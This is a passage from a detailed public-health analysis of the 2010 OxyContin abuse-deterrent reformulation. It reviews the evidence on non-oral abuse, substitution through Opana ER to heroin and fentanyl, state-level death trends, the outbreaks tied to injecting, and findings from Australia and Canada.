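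In a briefing document, FDA staff also distinguished snorting and injecting from abuse as a whole. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in a newsletter critical of the drug, quotes the document. FDA staff saw "fairly compelling" evidence that the new tablet had reduced non-oral abuse of OxyContin, mainly among people with advanced drug problems. They judged the evidence on overall OxyContin abuse "not robust" and could not say whether the change had reduced overdoses or brought a net public health benefit.

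The advisers largely agreed, voting 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the reformulation had reduced non-oral abuse. Only 2 of the 28 members thought it had reduced overall abuse, and only 1 thought it had reduced overdoses. Most who voted yes on non-oral abuse relied on the first study, though few considered the evidence better than moderate.

If a large share of users changed from snorting to swallowing, as Cicero and Ellis found, non-oral abuse would drop much more than abuse overall. The votes fit that explanation, but they don't prove that overall abuse stayed the same. A real reduction could have been too small for these studies to establish, or too hard to separate from the effects of other changes, such as police closing "pill mills" (clinics that sold prescriptions freely) and new treatment centres opening. Doctors may also have given the new tablet mainly to the patients they were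 most worried about, which would make it look worse than the comparison drugs.

The briefing document also included a survey of 320 health professionals who prescribed opioids. Nearly half wrongly believed either that abuse-deterrent pills were less addictive or that studies had proved the pills reduce abuse by people who swallow them. One adviser worried that the pills would give physicians a false sense of security. If doctors prescribe more freely as a result, some patients who would never have received the original drug could become addicted, and the rule for total harm doesn't count them.

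### How the denominator changes the result

Researchers measure how common abuse is by dividing the number of cases by a total, such as assessments or doses dispensed, but they have not agreed on which total to use. The choice can change the result considerably. In the first of the four FDA studies, non-oral abuse fell immediately by 52.1% per assessment but by only 32.2% per dose that local pharmacies dispensed.

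Each method has a weakness. About a fifth of the assessments involved people in drink-driving programmes, few of whom reported abusing opioids. If the clinics had assessed more drink-drivers after 2010, OxyContin abuse per assessment would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Dividing by doses avoids that problem but can hide part of the effect. If misusers lose interest in the new tablet, they stop seeking prescriptions for it, so the number of doses falls too. In the extreme case, abuse and doses both halve and the rate per dose does not change.

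The measured fall in abuse depends on the data source too. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), which covers 10 studies, reports that OxyContin abuse fell 48% in poison-centre data, 32% in a national treatment system and 27% among patients with prescriptions. All three figures account for changes in prescribing.

The problem is clearest with Xtampza ER, an oxycodone capsule that went on sale in 2016. It is filled with tiny spheres that are meant to keep releasing the drug slowly even if someone tampers with them. Severtson, Kreider and colleagues (2020), in *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER*, found 10 poison-centre cases involving the drug in its first three years and 5,292 involving immediate-release oxycodone, more than 500 times as many. But pharmacies had filled over 200 times as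 many prescriptions for immediate-release oxycodone, so its poison-centre rate per prescription was only 2.3 times that of Xtampza ER, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 4.3.

Severtson and colleagues also calculated poison-centre rates per unit of opioid dispensed, adjusted for strength, because a typical prescription contains much more drug for some products than for others. Of the three groups compared with Xtampza ER, immediate-release oxycodone had the lowest rate per prescription but the highest per unit of opioid.

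The other abuse-deterrent products, mostly OxyContin, did not do well on either measure. Their poison-centre rate per prescription was about twice that of slow-release opioids with no deterrent. This may reflect who was taking OxyContin more than the tablet itself, but it shows that an abuse-deterrent label doesn't guarantee a low abuse rate. People were still getting past the barrier years after the reformulation. Of 2,158 people entering treatment who had recently abused one of these products, 31% had snorted it and 16% had injected it.

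Burkett and colleagues later surveyed 628 American adults who had used oxycodone or hydrocodone in ways their doctor had not directed. Of these, 56 had used Xtampza ER in this way, and 23 of them had tampered with it. That is 3.7% of everyone surveyed but 41.1% of the drug's non-medical users. The table shows that drugs rank very differently on these two measures.

| Product | Non-medical users | Tampered with it, as a share of all 628 | Tampered with it, as a share of its non-medical users |
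|---|---|---|---|
| Xtampza ER | 56 | 4% | 41% |
| Other abuse-deterrent slow-release opioids | 256 | 13% | 32% |
| Slow-release opioids without a deterrent | 459 | 16% | 22% |
| Immediate-release oxycodone | 225 | 11% | 30% |

Xtampza ER has the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second, while the slow-release opioids without a deterrent have the highest in the first and the lowest in the second. Few people in the survey used Xtampza ER, so few could have tampered with it, but those who did use it often tampered with it. The first column is a better guide to how much each product contributes to total tampering, and the second comes closer to showing how well the deterrent works among people who use the product.

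Even the second column is an imperfect test of the barrier. About 36% of the Xtampza ER users had a moderate to severe drug problem according to a standard questionnaire, compared with 17% of the whole sample. Burkett and colleagues suggest that doctors may choose the drug for patients they already consider risky. With only 56 Xtampza ER users, the gap between that drug and the other abuse-deterrent products could also easily be due to chance.

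People can also tamper with a pill without defeating its safeguard. Nearly three-quarters of the people who tampered with Xtampza ER did so partly to make it easier to swallow, and as many wanted better pain relief, though 83% also wanted a stronger high. Burkett and colleagues report that most had handled the drug in ways that probably left its slow release intact. Respondents across the survey rated most kinds of tampering as moderately difficult on average. Collegium, which makes Xtampza ER, funded the work, and Dart, a co-author, had also spoken during Purdue's part of the 2020 FDA meeting.

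A safeguard that works can raise the tampering rate among current users. Suppose 100 people misuse a pill and 40 of them snort it. A new barrier drives 70 of the 100 away from the pill, and 15 of the remaining 30 manage to snort the new version. The share who snort has risen from 40% to 50%, but the number has fallen from 40 to 15. The share rose because the barrier drove away the people least willing to make an effort.

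To estimate *c*, *s* and *q* properly, researchers would need to start with everyone who misused the original pill and find out what each did next. None of the four FDA studies did this, and neither did the studies of Xtampza ER, which never had an easily abused earlier version. The interviews by Cicero and Ellis come closest, but they took place about four years after the change, relied on people's memories, and reached only those who had ended up in treatment.

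## Where OxyContin users turned after the 2010 reformulation

Heroin deaths in the United States changed little between 1999 and 2010, then more than tripled in four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing suggests that people who could no longer crush OxyContin took up heroin, and many of the patients whom Cicero and Ellis questioned said they had done so. But around 2010, states were also setting up prescription databases, police were closing pill mills, and heroin was getting cheaper. Because Purdue replaced the tablet everywhere at once, no part of the country could serve as a comparison.

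Economists have tried to address this by comparing states where OxyContin use had been heavy with states where it had not, and by looking for the month when the trends changed direction.

### Comparing states by their earlier misuse

Alpert and colleagues measured each state's *exposure* to the reformulation as the share of people aged 12 and over who told a national household survey that they had used OxyContin nonmedically in the past year. Averaged over 2004 to 2009, this share ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The harder tablet could push a larger share of people towards heroin in Rhode Island than in Illinois, because a larger share had been misusing OxyContin there. So if the reformulation caused the rise in heroin deaths, the rise should be steeper in states where misuse had been higher.

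The states with high rates of OxyContin misuse were scattered across the country, so a heroin wave in one region would not easily produce the same pattern. The four highest rates were in Rhode Island, West Virginia, Utah and Wisconsin. Rates probably varied in part because doctors disagreed about how to treat pain and prescribed different drugs in different places.

Comparing states works only if the new tablet reduced misuse more where misuse had been more common, and it did. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. Between the 2008–09 and 2012–13 surveys, it fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been least common. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with an extra fall of 0.8 percentage points.

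Alpert and colleagues then related exposure to deaths with this regression:

**Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × OxyContinₛ + εₛₜ**

- Yₛₜ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* in year *t*. (Here *s* stands for a state, not for the share of misusers who substitute.)
- αₛ is a constant for each state. It absorbs lasting differences between states, such as a long-established heroin market.
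- γₜ is a constant for each year. It absorbs anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national fall in the price of heroin.
- OxyContinₛ is the state's misuse rate before the reformulation, in per cent. It stays fixed over time.
- δₜ is the number the regression is meant to find: how many extra heroin deaths in year *t*, compared with 2009, went with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.
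- εₛₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

δ has a separate value for each year from 1999 to 2013, with 2009 set to zero. If the reformulation drove people to heroin, δ should stay near zero until 2010 and then rise.

δ measures the effect of the reformulation only if the *parallel-trends assumption* holds, meaning that heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would have kept moving together if Purdue had never changed the tablet. This can't be tested directly, but δ was close to zero throughout the years before 2010, which gives the assumption some support. Death rates were also similar. From 2000 to 2009, heroin killed an average of 0.84 people per 100,000 a year in the high-misuse states and 0.79 in the others. The rates diverged in 2011, and the gap kept growing through 2013.

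Parallel trends before the reformulation don't rule out some other event that affected the high-misuse states at about the same time, such as one of the many policies aimed at prescription opioids in general. If one of those policies had caused the rise in heroin deaths, deaths should have grown fastest where people misused painkillers of all kinds, not OxyContin in particular. Alpert and colleagues could test this because the two kinds of misuse only partly overlap across states (the correlation is 0.46). When they included both in the regression, the rise in heroin deaths followed OxyContin misuse alone. States with more painkiller misuse in general had, if anything, slightly smaller increases.

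Several other checks supported this result. The pattern held when exposure was measured by a state's supply of oxycodone relative to hydrocodone, a rival opioid, rather than by what people admit in surveys. It also held after excluding Florida, which had the best-known pill mills. Heroin prices did not fall further in the exposed states than elsewhere, and cocaine deaths showed no similar shift.

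### How many heroin deaths

Alpert and colleagues got a single figure by fitting a simpler version of the regression to data from 2008 to 2013. This version allows for earlier differences in trend and estimates a jump and a change in slope from 2011, by which time pharmacies had nearly run out of the old tablets. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse had added about 2.5 heroin deaths per 100,000 people a year. Rhode Island's misuse rate had been 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, so the model predicts about 2.2 more deaths per 100,000 there, roughly twice the national heroin death rate before the reformulation.

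Dividing the 2.5 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people by the 0.8-point fall in OxyContin misuse gives the paper's headline estimate of 3.1 extra deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall. Since one percentage point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, the estimate amounts to about three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

Three deaths a year for every 1,000 people who gave up misusing OxyContin is a surprisingly large number. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018), the working paper that the Cato Institute relies on, puts a heroin user's yearly chance of a fatal overdose at about 0.5%. At that rate, three deaths a year would imply around 600 heroin users. It's hard to believe that 600 of those 1,000 people took up heroin, since the survey counts anyone who misused OxyContin even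 once in the past year.

Part of the puzzle may be that people under-report drug use in surveys. The true fall in misuse could therefore be larger than the measured one, which would spread the same deaths over more people. People new to heroin may also be more likely to overdose than experienced users. The estimate of 2.5 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 4.6, and the 0.8-point fall in misuse shrinks to 0.4 points if measured from the 2004 to 2007 surveys instead of 2008–09. The evidence that the reformulation raised heroin deaths is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

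The same goes for the paper's best-known claim, that the reformulation may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues used the regression to predict heroin deaths in a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, and attributed all deaths above that prediction to the reformulation. This came to 1.10 deaths per 100,000 in 2013. No such state exists, so the figure is an extrapolation, as they acknowledge. A rougher calculation gives a smaller estimate. National misuse averaged 0.57% before the reformulation and fell by about 40%, or 0.23 percentage points. At 3.1 deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point, that is 0.7 deaths per 100,000, which would be about half of the rise.

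Other data also suggest that more people were using heroin, not just that heroin had become deadlier. By 2012, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with 51 more heroin admissions per 100,000 people at publicly funded treatment centres, compared with 1.7 more heroin deaths per 100,000. The extra deaths were concentrated among men and people aged 25 to 64, with no detectable increase among people over 65. This fits earlier research finding that OxyContin appealed most to young men, while women and older people tended to prefer hydrocodone.

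In states with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation, deaths from oxycodone and similar opioids seem to have fallen afterward and deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl seem to have risen, though both results are uncertain. Alpert and colleagues detected no change in overdose deaths from all drugs together. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.3 deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of earlier misuse, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 fewer deaths to 7 more. That range includes both a real fall in total deaths and a rise larger than the one in heroin deaths alone. The result is too uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that switching "completely unraveled the benefits of the reformulation."

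The design is also weaker for these totals than for heroin. Deaths from prescription opioids were already growing faster in the high-misuse states before 2010, so this comparison lacks the parallel trends that made the heroin comparison convincing. The regression estimate relies on the assumption that the earlier difference in growth would have continued in a straight line.

### Dating the change to the month

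Yearly data make it difficult to separate an event in August 2010 from one in early 2011, so Evans and colleagues used monthly death records to estimate when the trend in heroin deaths changed. They took the national heroin death rate from 2004 to 2014 and, for every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, fitted one curve to the data before that month and another to the data after it. For each month they calculated an F-statistic, which measures how much better the two curves fit than a single unbroken curve. The month with the highest F-statistic is the most likely date of the change.

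Evans and colleagues tested for a break in the trend in heroin deaths and found one in September 2010. The F-statistic was 99.8, and a value above about 8 would have been enough to reject an unbroken trend. In a large set of insurance claims, the amount of oxycodone that doctors prescribed stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue switched to the reformulated tablets. They ran the same test on seven other opioids and found no significant downturn in any of them that quarter, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

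They also accounted for how easy heroin was to get, which the first study had left out. Finding a dealer used to be hard outside the big cities. By 2010, Mexican suppliers had spread into suburbs and rural areas, and some took orders by phone and sent a driver. The price of a gram of pure heroin fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. But some states still had much bigger heroin markets than others.

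Evans and colleagues sorted the states into four groups by whether they were above or below the median for oxycodone shipments and for heroin deaths in 2008 and 2009. They used the heroin death rate as a sign of how available heroin was. Using data through 2012, they estimated how much the trend in deaths changed in each group after August 2010. The table uses those estimates to show how many more or fewer people per 100,000 were dying each month two years after the reformulation than if the earlier trend had continued. Before the reformulation, heroin and other opioids together killed about 0.53 people per 100,000 a month.

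| States | Heroin deaths | Other opioid deaths | Deaths from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxycodone, little heroin | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| High oxycodone, little heroin | +0.06 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Low oxycodone, much heroin | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| High oxycodone, much heroin | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.02 |

The most informative comparison is between the two groups with high oxycodone use, because the new tablet could affect many people in both. Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined fell well below the earlier trend where heroin was scarce, but did not fall where it was plentiful. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014) and is good evidence for the conditional view.

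The table is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim of one-for-one replacement. That claim comes from testing for a break in heroin and opioid deaths combined, for the whole country. August 2010 was again the most likely date, but the F-statistic was only 1.21, far too low to establish that anything had changed. So "one-for-one" means that Evans and colleagues could not detect a net change nationally, although combined deaths grew more slowly than before in three of their four groups of states. Those slowdowns may have had other causes, since the trends within a group also reflect everything else that happened after 2010. They also mostly disappear when the data run to the end of 2014, by which time fentanyl was spreading through the heroin supply.

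Deaths can stay level even if most people who stop using OxyContin never use heroin. Evans and colleagues estimated that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5% of people who use heroin. If those averages applied to the same person, the relative harm of switching, *r*, would be about 3.3. With *k* = 1 in the rule for total harm, deaths would stay level if about seven people quit for every three who moved to heroin. This would explain how the number of people misusing opioids or heroin could have fallen, as Evans and colleagues think it probably did, without a visible drop in deaths. The true *r* for OxyContin users was probably lower than 3.3, though, because crushing a high-dose tablet is more dangerous than most recreational painkiller use.

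The crackdown on Florida's pill mills is the most serious rival explanation. In 2009 a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments went to Florida, and people drove there from as far away as Ohio and Kentucky to buy pills. Closing the clinics could have pushed their customers to heroin, just as the reformulation did. But the toughest measures came in the second half of 2011, too late to explain a break in September 2010. Evans and colleagues used Florida hospital records to identify the states whose residents had been travelling there for opioids. In states with little connection to the pill mills, heroin deaths still turned upwards in August 2010. In the other states, deaths also visibly turned upwards then, but the best-fitting date was October 2011, when the last of Florida's new rules took effect. The crackdown therefore seems to have pushed some additional people to heroin, but Evans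 and colleagues estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in those states.

### Opana ER and the second move to heroin

Opana ER, a slow-release prescription opioid made by Endo, was a closer substitute for the old OxyContin than heroin was. Its strongest tablets held up to 24 times as much drug as a typical opioid pill, and until 2012 people could crush them. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) examined what happened to Opana ER after the August 2010 reformulation. They could follow individual brands because lawsuits against opioid makers had forced the release of government records on shipments to American pharmacies, hospitals and doctors. Earlier researchers used records that listed only active ingredients.

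Shipments of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after the OxyContin reformulation. Measured by strength, the growth equalled about 41% of the national decline in OxyContin over the same period. Opana ER replaced almost all of the lost OxyContin in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3% of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

Graham and colleagues then used the exposure design, measuring exposure by earlier OxyContin shipments instead of survey answers. Opana ER use rose more in states that had received more OxyContin, starting right after the reformulation. Use of hydrocodone, codeine and other brands of oxycodone did not follow the same pattern. This suggests that people wanted a high-dose pill they could still crush, not just any legal opioid.

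Estimates of how much of the lost OxyContin was replaced by Opana ER vary with the method. Comparing states gives about 50%, but Opana ER was already growing faster in states with heavy OxyContin use before August 2010. Allowing for that earlier growth gives 28%. Several states alleged in lawsuits against Endo that part of the growth came from the company sending sales staff to doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin. The estimates also include ordinary patients whose doctors changed their prescription, because shipment records don't show who misused a pill. Graham and colleagues argue that misuse accounted for much of the switch to Opana ER, since the main practical difference between the two drugs at that point was that only OxyContin resisted crushing.

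In February 2012 Endo began shipping a crush-resistant Opana ER, and sales soon fell back to their level before the OxyContin reformulation. Some people kept using the new version by injecting it, which led to the Indiana HIV outbreak. Many others appear to have moved to heroin. Adjusted for earlier OxyContin use, heroin deaths followed similar paths in states with high and low Opana ER use until 2012, then rose much faster in the high-use states. For the same amount of drug, adjusted for strength, Opana ER shipments predicted two to three times as many additional heroin deaths in 2013 as earlier OxyContin shipments did.

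In states where Opana ER was popular, people seem to have moved away from OxyContin in two steps. They first switched to Opana ER, the closest legal substitute that was not yet abuse-deterrent, and then to heroin when Opana ER also became harder to abuse. This order makes sense because someone who already had a prescription for OxyContin could ask the same doctor for Opana ER, knew what dose was in the tablet, and didn't have to find a dealer. Heroin was cheaper, but switching to it meant a bigger change in how a person lived.

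Many people must have gone directly from OxyContin to heroin, because national heroin deaths began to climb within weeks of the reformulation, long before any change to Opana ER. The evidence for the two-step route comes entirely from comparing states. No study followed individuals from one drug to the next, and interviews would easily miss the middle step, because someone who had used Opana ER for a year in between might still answer "heroin" when asked in 2014 what had replaced OxyContin.

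Graham and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if Opana ER use had stayed at its earlier level after August 2010. In the simulation, heroin deaths grow by 231% between 2009 and 2016 instead of the actual 343%. This probably exaggerates the harm that Opana ER did, because the simulation removes the extra Opana ER use without moving any of those users to heroin earlier, which the rest of the paper suggests would have happened. Graham and colleagues recognise that the pill may partly have delayed a switch to heroin that was coming anyway. They also suggest that it may have drawn more people into addiction, leaving more at risk when Endo changed the tablet, but state death rates can't separate the two explanations.

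Alpert and colleagues found that the reformulation's effect on heroin deaths grew each year. For each point of earlier misuse, it was 1.2 deaths per 100,000 in 2011, 1.9 in 2012 and 2.5 in 2013. They had thought deaths might instead jump at once, when inexperienced users first tried heroin. The second reformulation would help explain the steady growth, because former Opana ER users began turning to heroin from 2012. When Graham and colleagues added Opana ER to their own version of the regression, the part of the later rise in heroin deaths that followed earlier OxyContin use shrank by 15–20%. Growth in the illegal market may be another reason. Powell and Pacula (2021) concluded in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* that the reformulation stimulated that market over the longer run.

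Leaving Opana ER crushable would not have solved the problem, because deaths from prescription opioids kept rising in the states that used it most. Graham and colleagues argue that regulators should have combined both reformulations with easy access to methadone and buprenorphine, opioids that doctors use to treat addiction, so that people leaving OxyContin had a safer alternative to Opana ER and heroin.

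## Whether total drug harm fell, held level or rose

Studies that end in 2013 or 2014 found that heroin deaths rose, but their estimates for all overdoses combined are too imprecise to show whether the reformulation did more harm than good. Powell and Pacula extended the comparison of states to 2017 and got a much clearer result. States where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010 later had far more overdose deaths. Researchers in Australia, and a team using an American household survey, found much less harm or none.

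### Overdose deaths up to 2017

Powell and Pacula, like Alpert and colleagues, measured a state's exposure by its rate of OxyContin misuse from 2004 to 2009. They held constant its misuse of painkillers in general. States typically differed by 0.23 percentage points (one standard deviation). From 2010 to 2017, overdose deaths per 100,000 people rose by 4.7 more in a state with that much more OxyContin misuse. Most of the extra deaths (an estimated 4.5 per 100,000) involved synthetic opioids, by then mainly illegally made fentanyl.

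Heroin deaths in the exposed states began to rise faster than in other states in 2011, and the gap grew until 2016. Synthetic opioid deaths showed no difference until 2013, then climbed steeply. Cocaine deaths followed the same delayed pattern and reached 1.3 more per 100,000 for the same difference in misuse. The figures for each drug add up to more than the total because a death involving two drugs counts under both.

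Powell and Pacula also estimated the national effect by extrapolating to zero OxyContin misuse, as Alpert and colleagues had done for heroin. They estimated that the reformulation added 1.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2013, a 14% increase, and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the death rate. The national estimate is much less reliable than the comparison between states, and it implies that overdose deaths would have started falling gradually after 2010 if Purdue had not changed the tablet. Powell and Pacula think better prescribing policies could explain such a fall, but acknowledge that they may have extrapolated too far.

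Powell and Pacula found that first-time admissions to publicly funded treatment centres rose faster in the exposed states, both for heroin and for opioids as a whole. They did not find the gradual benefit that supporters of the new tablet had hoped for, in which fewer people would start misusing OxyContin, fewer would become addicted, and deaths would eventually fall. First-time admissions are a delayed measure of new addiction, though, since someone who first seeks help in 2014 may have been addicted since 2008.

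*Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a review, describes a study in which new nonmedical use of OxyContin halved among people aged 12 to 21 between 2010 and 2012. New misuse of other prescription opioids did not fall in the same way. The abuse-deterrent tablet may therefore have deterred young people from OxyContin without much reducing the number who developed an opioid problem.

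### How new demand could change the drug

In Powell and Pacula's explanation, people left a medical market, where a factory controls the dose, for an illegal one where buyers can't check what they are getting, and the illegal market grew. Suppliers needed time to meet the extra demand for heroin, and they did so partly by using fentanyl as a cheap filler in bags they sold as heroin. Fentanyl is much more potent, so deaths rose faster than the number of users. Some of the fentanyl then got into other drugs.

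The cocaine results give this account some support. Cocaine deaths rose only after fentanyl arrived. If former OxyContin users had simply taken up cocaine, those deaths should have risen straight after the reformulation, as heroin deaths did. When Powell and Pacula left out cocaine deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid, the increase almost disappeared. Dealers may have mixed fentanyl into cocaine, by accident or on purpose, or users may have been taking both. If dealers mixed them, some of the people who died may never have misused a painkiller.

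In the rule for total harm, *c*·*k* + *s*·*r*, the relative harm of the substitute, *r*, can change after people have switched, as fentanyl shows. Take the invented example in which 40% of misusers continue, 50% substitute and 10% quit, with *k* at 0.7. If the substitute is 1.2 times as harmful as the original, total harm falls to 88% of its earlier level. If suppliers then alter the substitute so that *r* rises to 3, total harm rises to 178% of that earlier level, even though every user is still making the same choice.

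### Whether fentanyl would have come anyway

One objection is that fentanyl may have spread for reasons unrelated to the reformulation. Traffickers may have sent it first to places near their supply routes, or to places where dealers sold heroin as a powder that was easy to mix with fentanyl. If those places also had a history of OxyContin misuse, the regression would attribute deaths to the reformulation that it did not cause.

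The flat trend before 2010 made the heroin result convincing, but it helps much less here. Deaths from illegal fentanyl did not rise sharply until 2013, so the earlier data could not show which states were more vulnerable to fentanyl.

Other evidence counts against a coincidence. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the later deaths. A purely regional spread is unlikely, as it was for heroin, because the high-misuse states were scattered. The results also held when Powell and Pacula adjusted for each state's population and for the share of residents who were white, foreign-born or aged 25 to 44. But they did not adjust for the type of heroin on sale or for supply routes, which are the most plausible reasons for fentanyl to reach some states first.

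The reformulation could have led to fentanyl deaths even if fentanyl did not follow demand. If fentanyl had reached every state at the same time, it would still have killed more people where more people were using heroin, and heroin deaths in the exposed states had been rising for two years by then. There is therefore a good case that the reformulation put people at risk from fentanyl. The claim that it drew fentanyl into the market is more speculative, and the size of the effect depends on how much of fentanyl's geographic spread was due to chance.

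Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, argue that the shift to illegal opioids was caused by a shrinking supply of prescription opioids in general, rather than by the reformulation. They examined 9,419 opioid overdose deaths in West Virginia from 2005 to 2020 to estimate when illegal opioids began to account for a growing share. Candidate dates included the reformulation and the third quarter of 2011, when shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets to the state peaked. With six months allowed for an effect to appear, the 2011 date fitted better than the reformulation date by 3.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models, which makes it roughly seven times as well supported.

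The later date is weaker evidence against the reformulation explanation than it appears. The shipment data left out Opana ER, which replaced almost all of the lost OxyContin in some states, including West Virginia, so a delayed move to heroin would be expected there. Lundstrom and colleagues also measured each drug's share of opioid deaths, not the number of deaths, so their results can't show whether total harm rose. They rightly note that most of the opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, which left OxyContin users with plenty of other pills to try.

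Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Zhang and Guth, which concluded that most OxyContin users moved to generic oxycodone and that deaths from illegal opioids began rising nearly two years after the reformulation. That timing is hard to reconcile with the monthly death records, in which heroin deaths began rising within weeks.

### Reformulated Opana ER and the move to injecting

Opana ER's crush-resistant design seems to have made misuse of the drug itself more dangerous. The tablet, which Endo introduced in February 2012, stopped people from snorting the drug, but they could still dissolve the tablet and inject it. Graham and colleagues note that FDA had spotted this weakness and therefore refused some of the abuse-deterrent claims Endo wanted on the label. They also cite several public health reports that the new design set off a surge in injecting.

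In August 2012, within months of the reformulation, Tennessee's health department sent out an alert about a blood-clotting illness among people who injected drugs. It resembled thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, which is often fatal without treatment. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports that the odds of having injected the reformulated tablet were 35 times as high among patients as in a comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 312, so the size of the risk is very uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Graham and colleagues describe an ingredient in the crush-resistant coating as the suspected cause, which would mean the safeguard itself was poisoning people.

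The HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, is better known, but its link to the new tablet is weaker. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that the county normally had fewer than five new HIV cases a year. By April 21, 2015, health officials had diagnosed 135 people in a community of 4,200. All 108 patients who said they injected drugs had injected oxymorphone, the opioid in Opana ER. They injected between 4 and 15 times a day, usually with shared syringes. Of the 135 patients, 114 also had hepatitis C. According to *Harm reduction in the USA*, the county had 181 new HIV infections that year, at a time when Indiana still banned syringe exchanges.

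Conrad and colleagues found that people in Scott County most often injected 40 mg oxymorphone tablets that were not designed to resist crushing or dissolving, although the usual account is that the crush-resistant tablet drove them to needles. People may have learned to inject because of the 2012 crush-resistant tablet and then kept injecting whatever oxymorphone they could get, but Conrad and colleagues did not test that idea. The outbreak is therefore strong evidence of the danger of injecting oxymorphone where clean needles are scarce, but weaker evidence about the reformulation. The Tennessee cases are better evidence against the new tablet, because investigators there linked the illness specifically to that version.

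In 2017 FDA asked for the reformulated Opana ER to come off the market, and Endo complied.

### Australia and Canada

Australia replaced its original OxyContin in April 2014. The National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre (NDARC) in Sydney led the main evaluation, called NOMAD, which drew on 17 data sources. One was a group of 606 people who had tampered with opioids, surveyed before and after the change. Their use of OxyContin fell, and they showed no sign of switching to other opioids.

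In the wider population, though, sales of high-strength tablets fell while sales of weaker ones rose, and total opioid use kept growing at about the same rate as before. The researchers found no change in hospital admissions, emergency visits or ambulance calls for overdoses. NDARC's explanation is that about 2.9 million Australians had an opioid prescription in 2014, while only about 93,000 people injected drugs. Changing the habits of such a small group will barely affect national sales. This explains the overdose results less well, because people who inject drugs account for more than their share of overdoses. Some data sets also didn't record which opioid was involved, which could hide a real change. Mundipharma Australia, which sells OxyContin there, paid for part of the study.

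*Person-level changes in oxycodone use after the introduction of a tamper-resistant formulation* (Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) did find switching in Australia, but among patients with prescriptions. It compared 6,195 people who were taking slow-release oxycodone just before the change with 6,702 who were taking it a year earlier, following each group for eight months. The new tablet did not lead more people to stop taking strong opioids altogether, but more of them switched drugs, especially the young. Among patients under 45, 14.6% moved to another strong opioid, up from 8.8% the year before. The share moving to morphine rose from 0.8% to 3.5%.

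Dispensing of the strongest tablets fell by 31.5% among people under 65 and did not clearly change among older people, which suggests that some of the lost demand came from misuse. Calls to a regional poisons line about deliberate overdoses of swallowed oxycodone rose by 31% immediately after the change, while calls about injected oxycodone held steady. But we can't tell from prescription records who was misusing a drug, and the rise in morphine among younger patients is a difference between 44 people and 11. Schaffer and colleagues and the NOMAD team may both be right, because patients can ask a doctor for a different drug more easily than people who buy pills on the street can.

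Canada, which allowed crushable generics, shows how much the choice of substitute can depend on who pays. Gomes, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada*, found that pharmacies dispensed 26.4 slow-release oxycodone tablets a month per 100 people in February 2012, when Purdue switched to the harder tablet. By April 2016 they dispensed 14.6, a fall of 44.6%. The generics arrived in December 2012 but did not reverse the decline.

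Use of the generics varied widely by province. By April 2016 they made up 55.0% of slow-release oxycodone tablets in Quebec, 26.9% in British Columbia, 16.7% in Ontario and 1.6% in Prince Edward Island. Quebec's public drug plan covered both versions and favoured the cheaper one, and pharmacists could swap them unless the doctor objected. Most other provinces refused to cover the generic. Coverage was not the only factor, however, since the generic's share in British Columbia did not change in the 14 months after the province's plan stopped paying for it in February 2015.

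The national fall doesn't isolate the new tablet's effect either, because most provinces restricted coverage of slow-release oxycodone at the same time. Alberta, the only province to cover the new tablet fully, saw little change in dispensing when the tablet arrived. Gomes and colleagues had no data on overdoses, so their figures don't show whether Quebec's many crushable tablets did any harm.

### The survey of former OxyContin misusers

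*The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct American challenge to the claim that the new tablet pushed people to heroin. The research team, several of whom worked at FDA, used the national household survey to study 81,400 adults who had misused a prescription painkiller before the reformulation. About 17,000 had misused OxyContin, and the rest had misused only other painkillers. If the claim were right, heroin use should have grown more in the OxyContin group.

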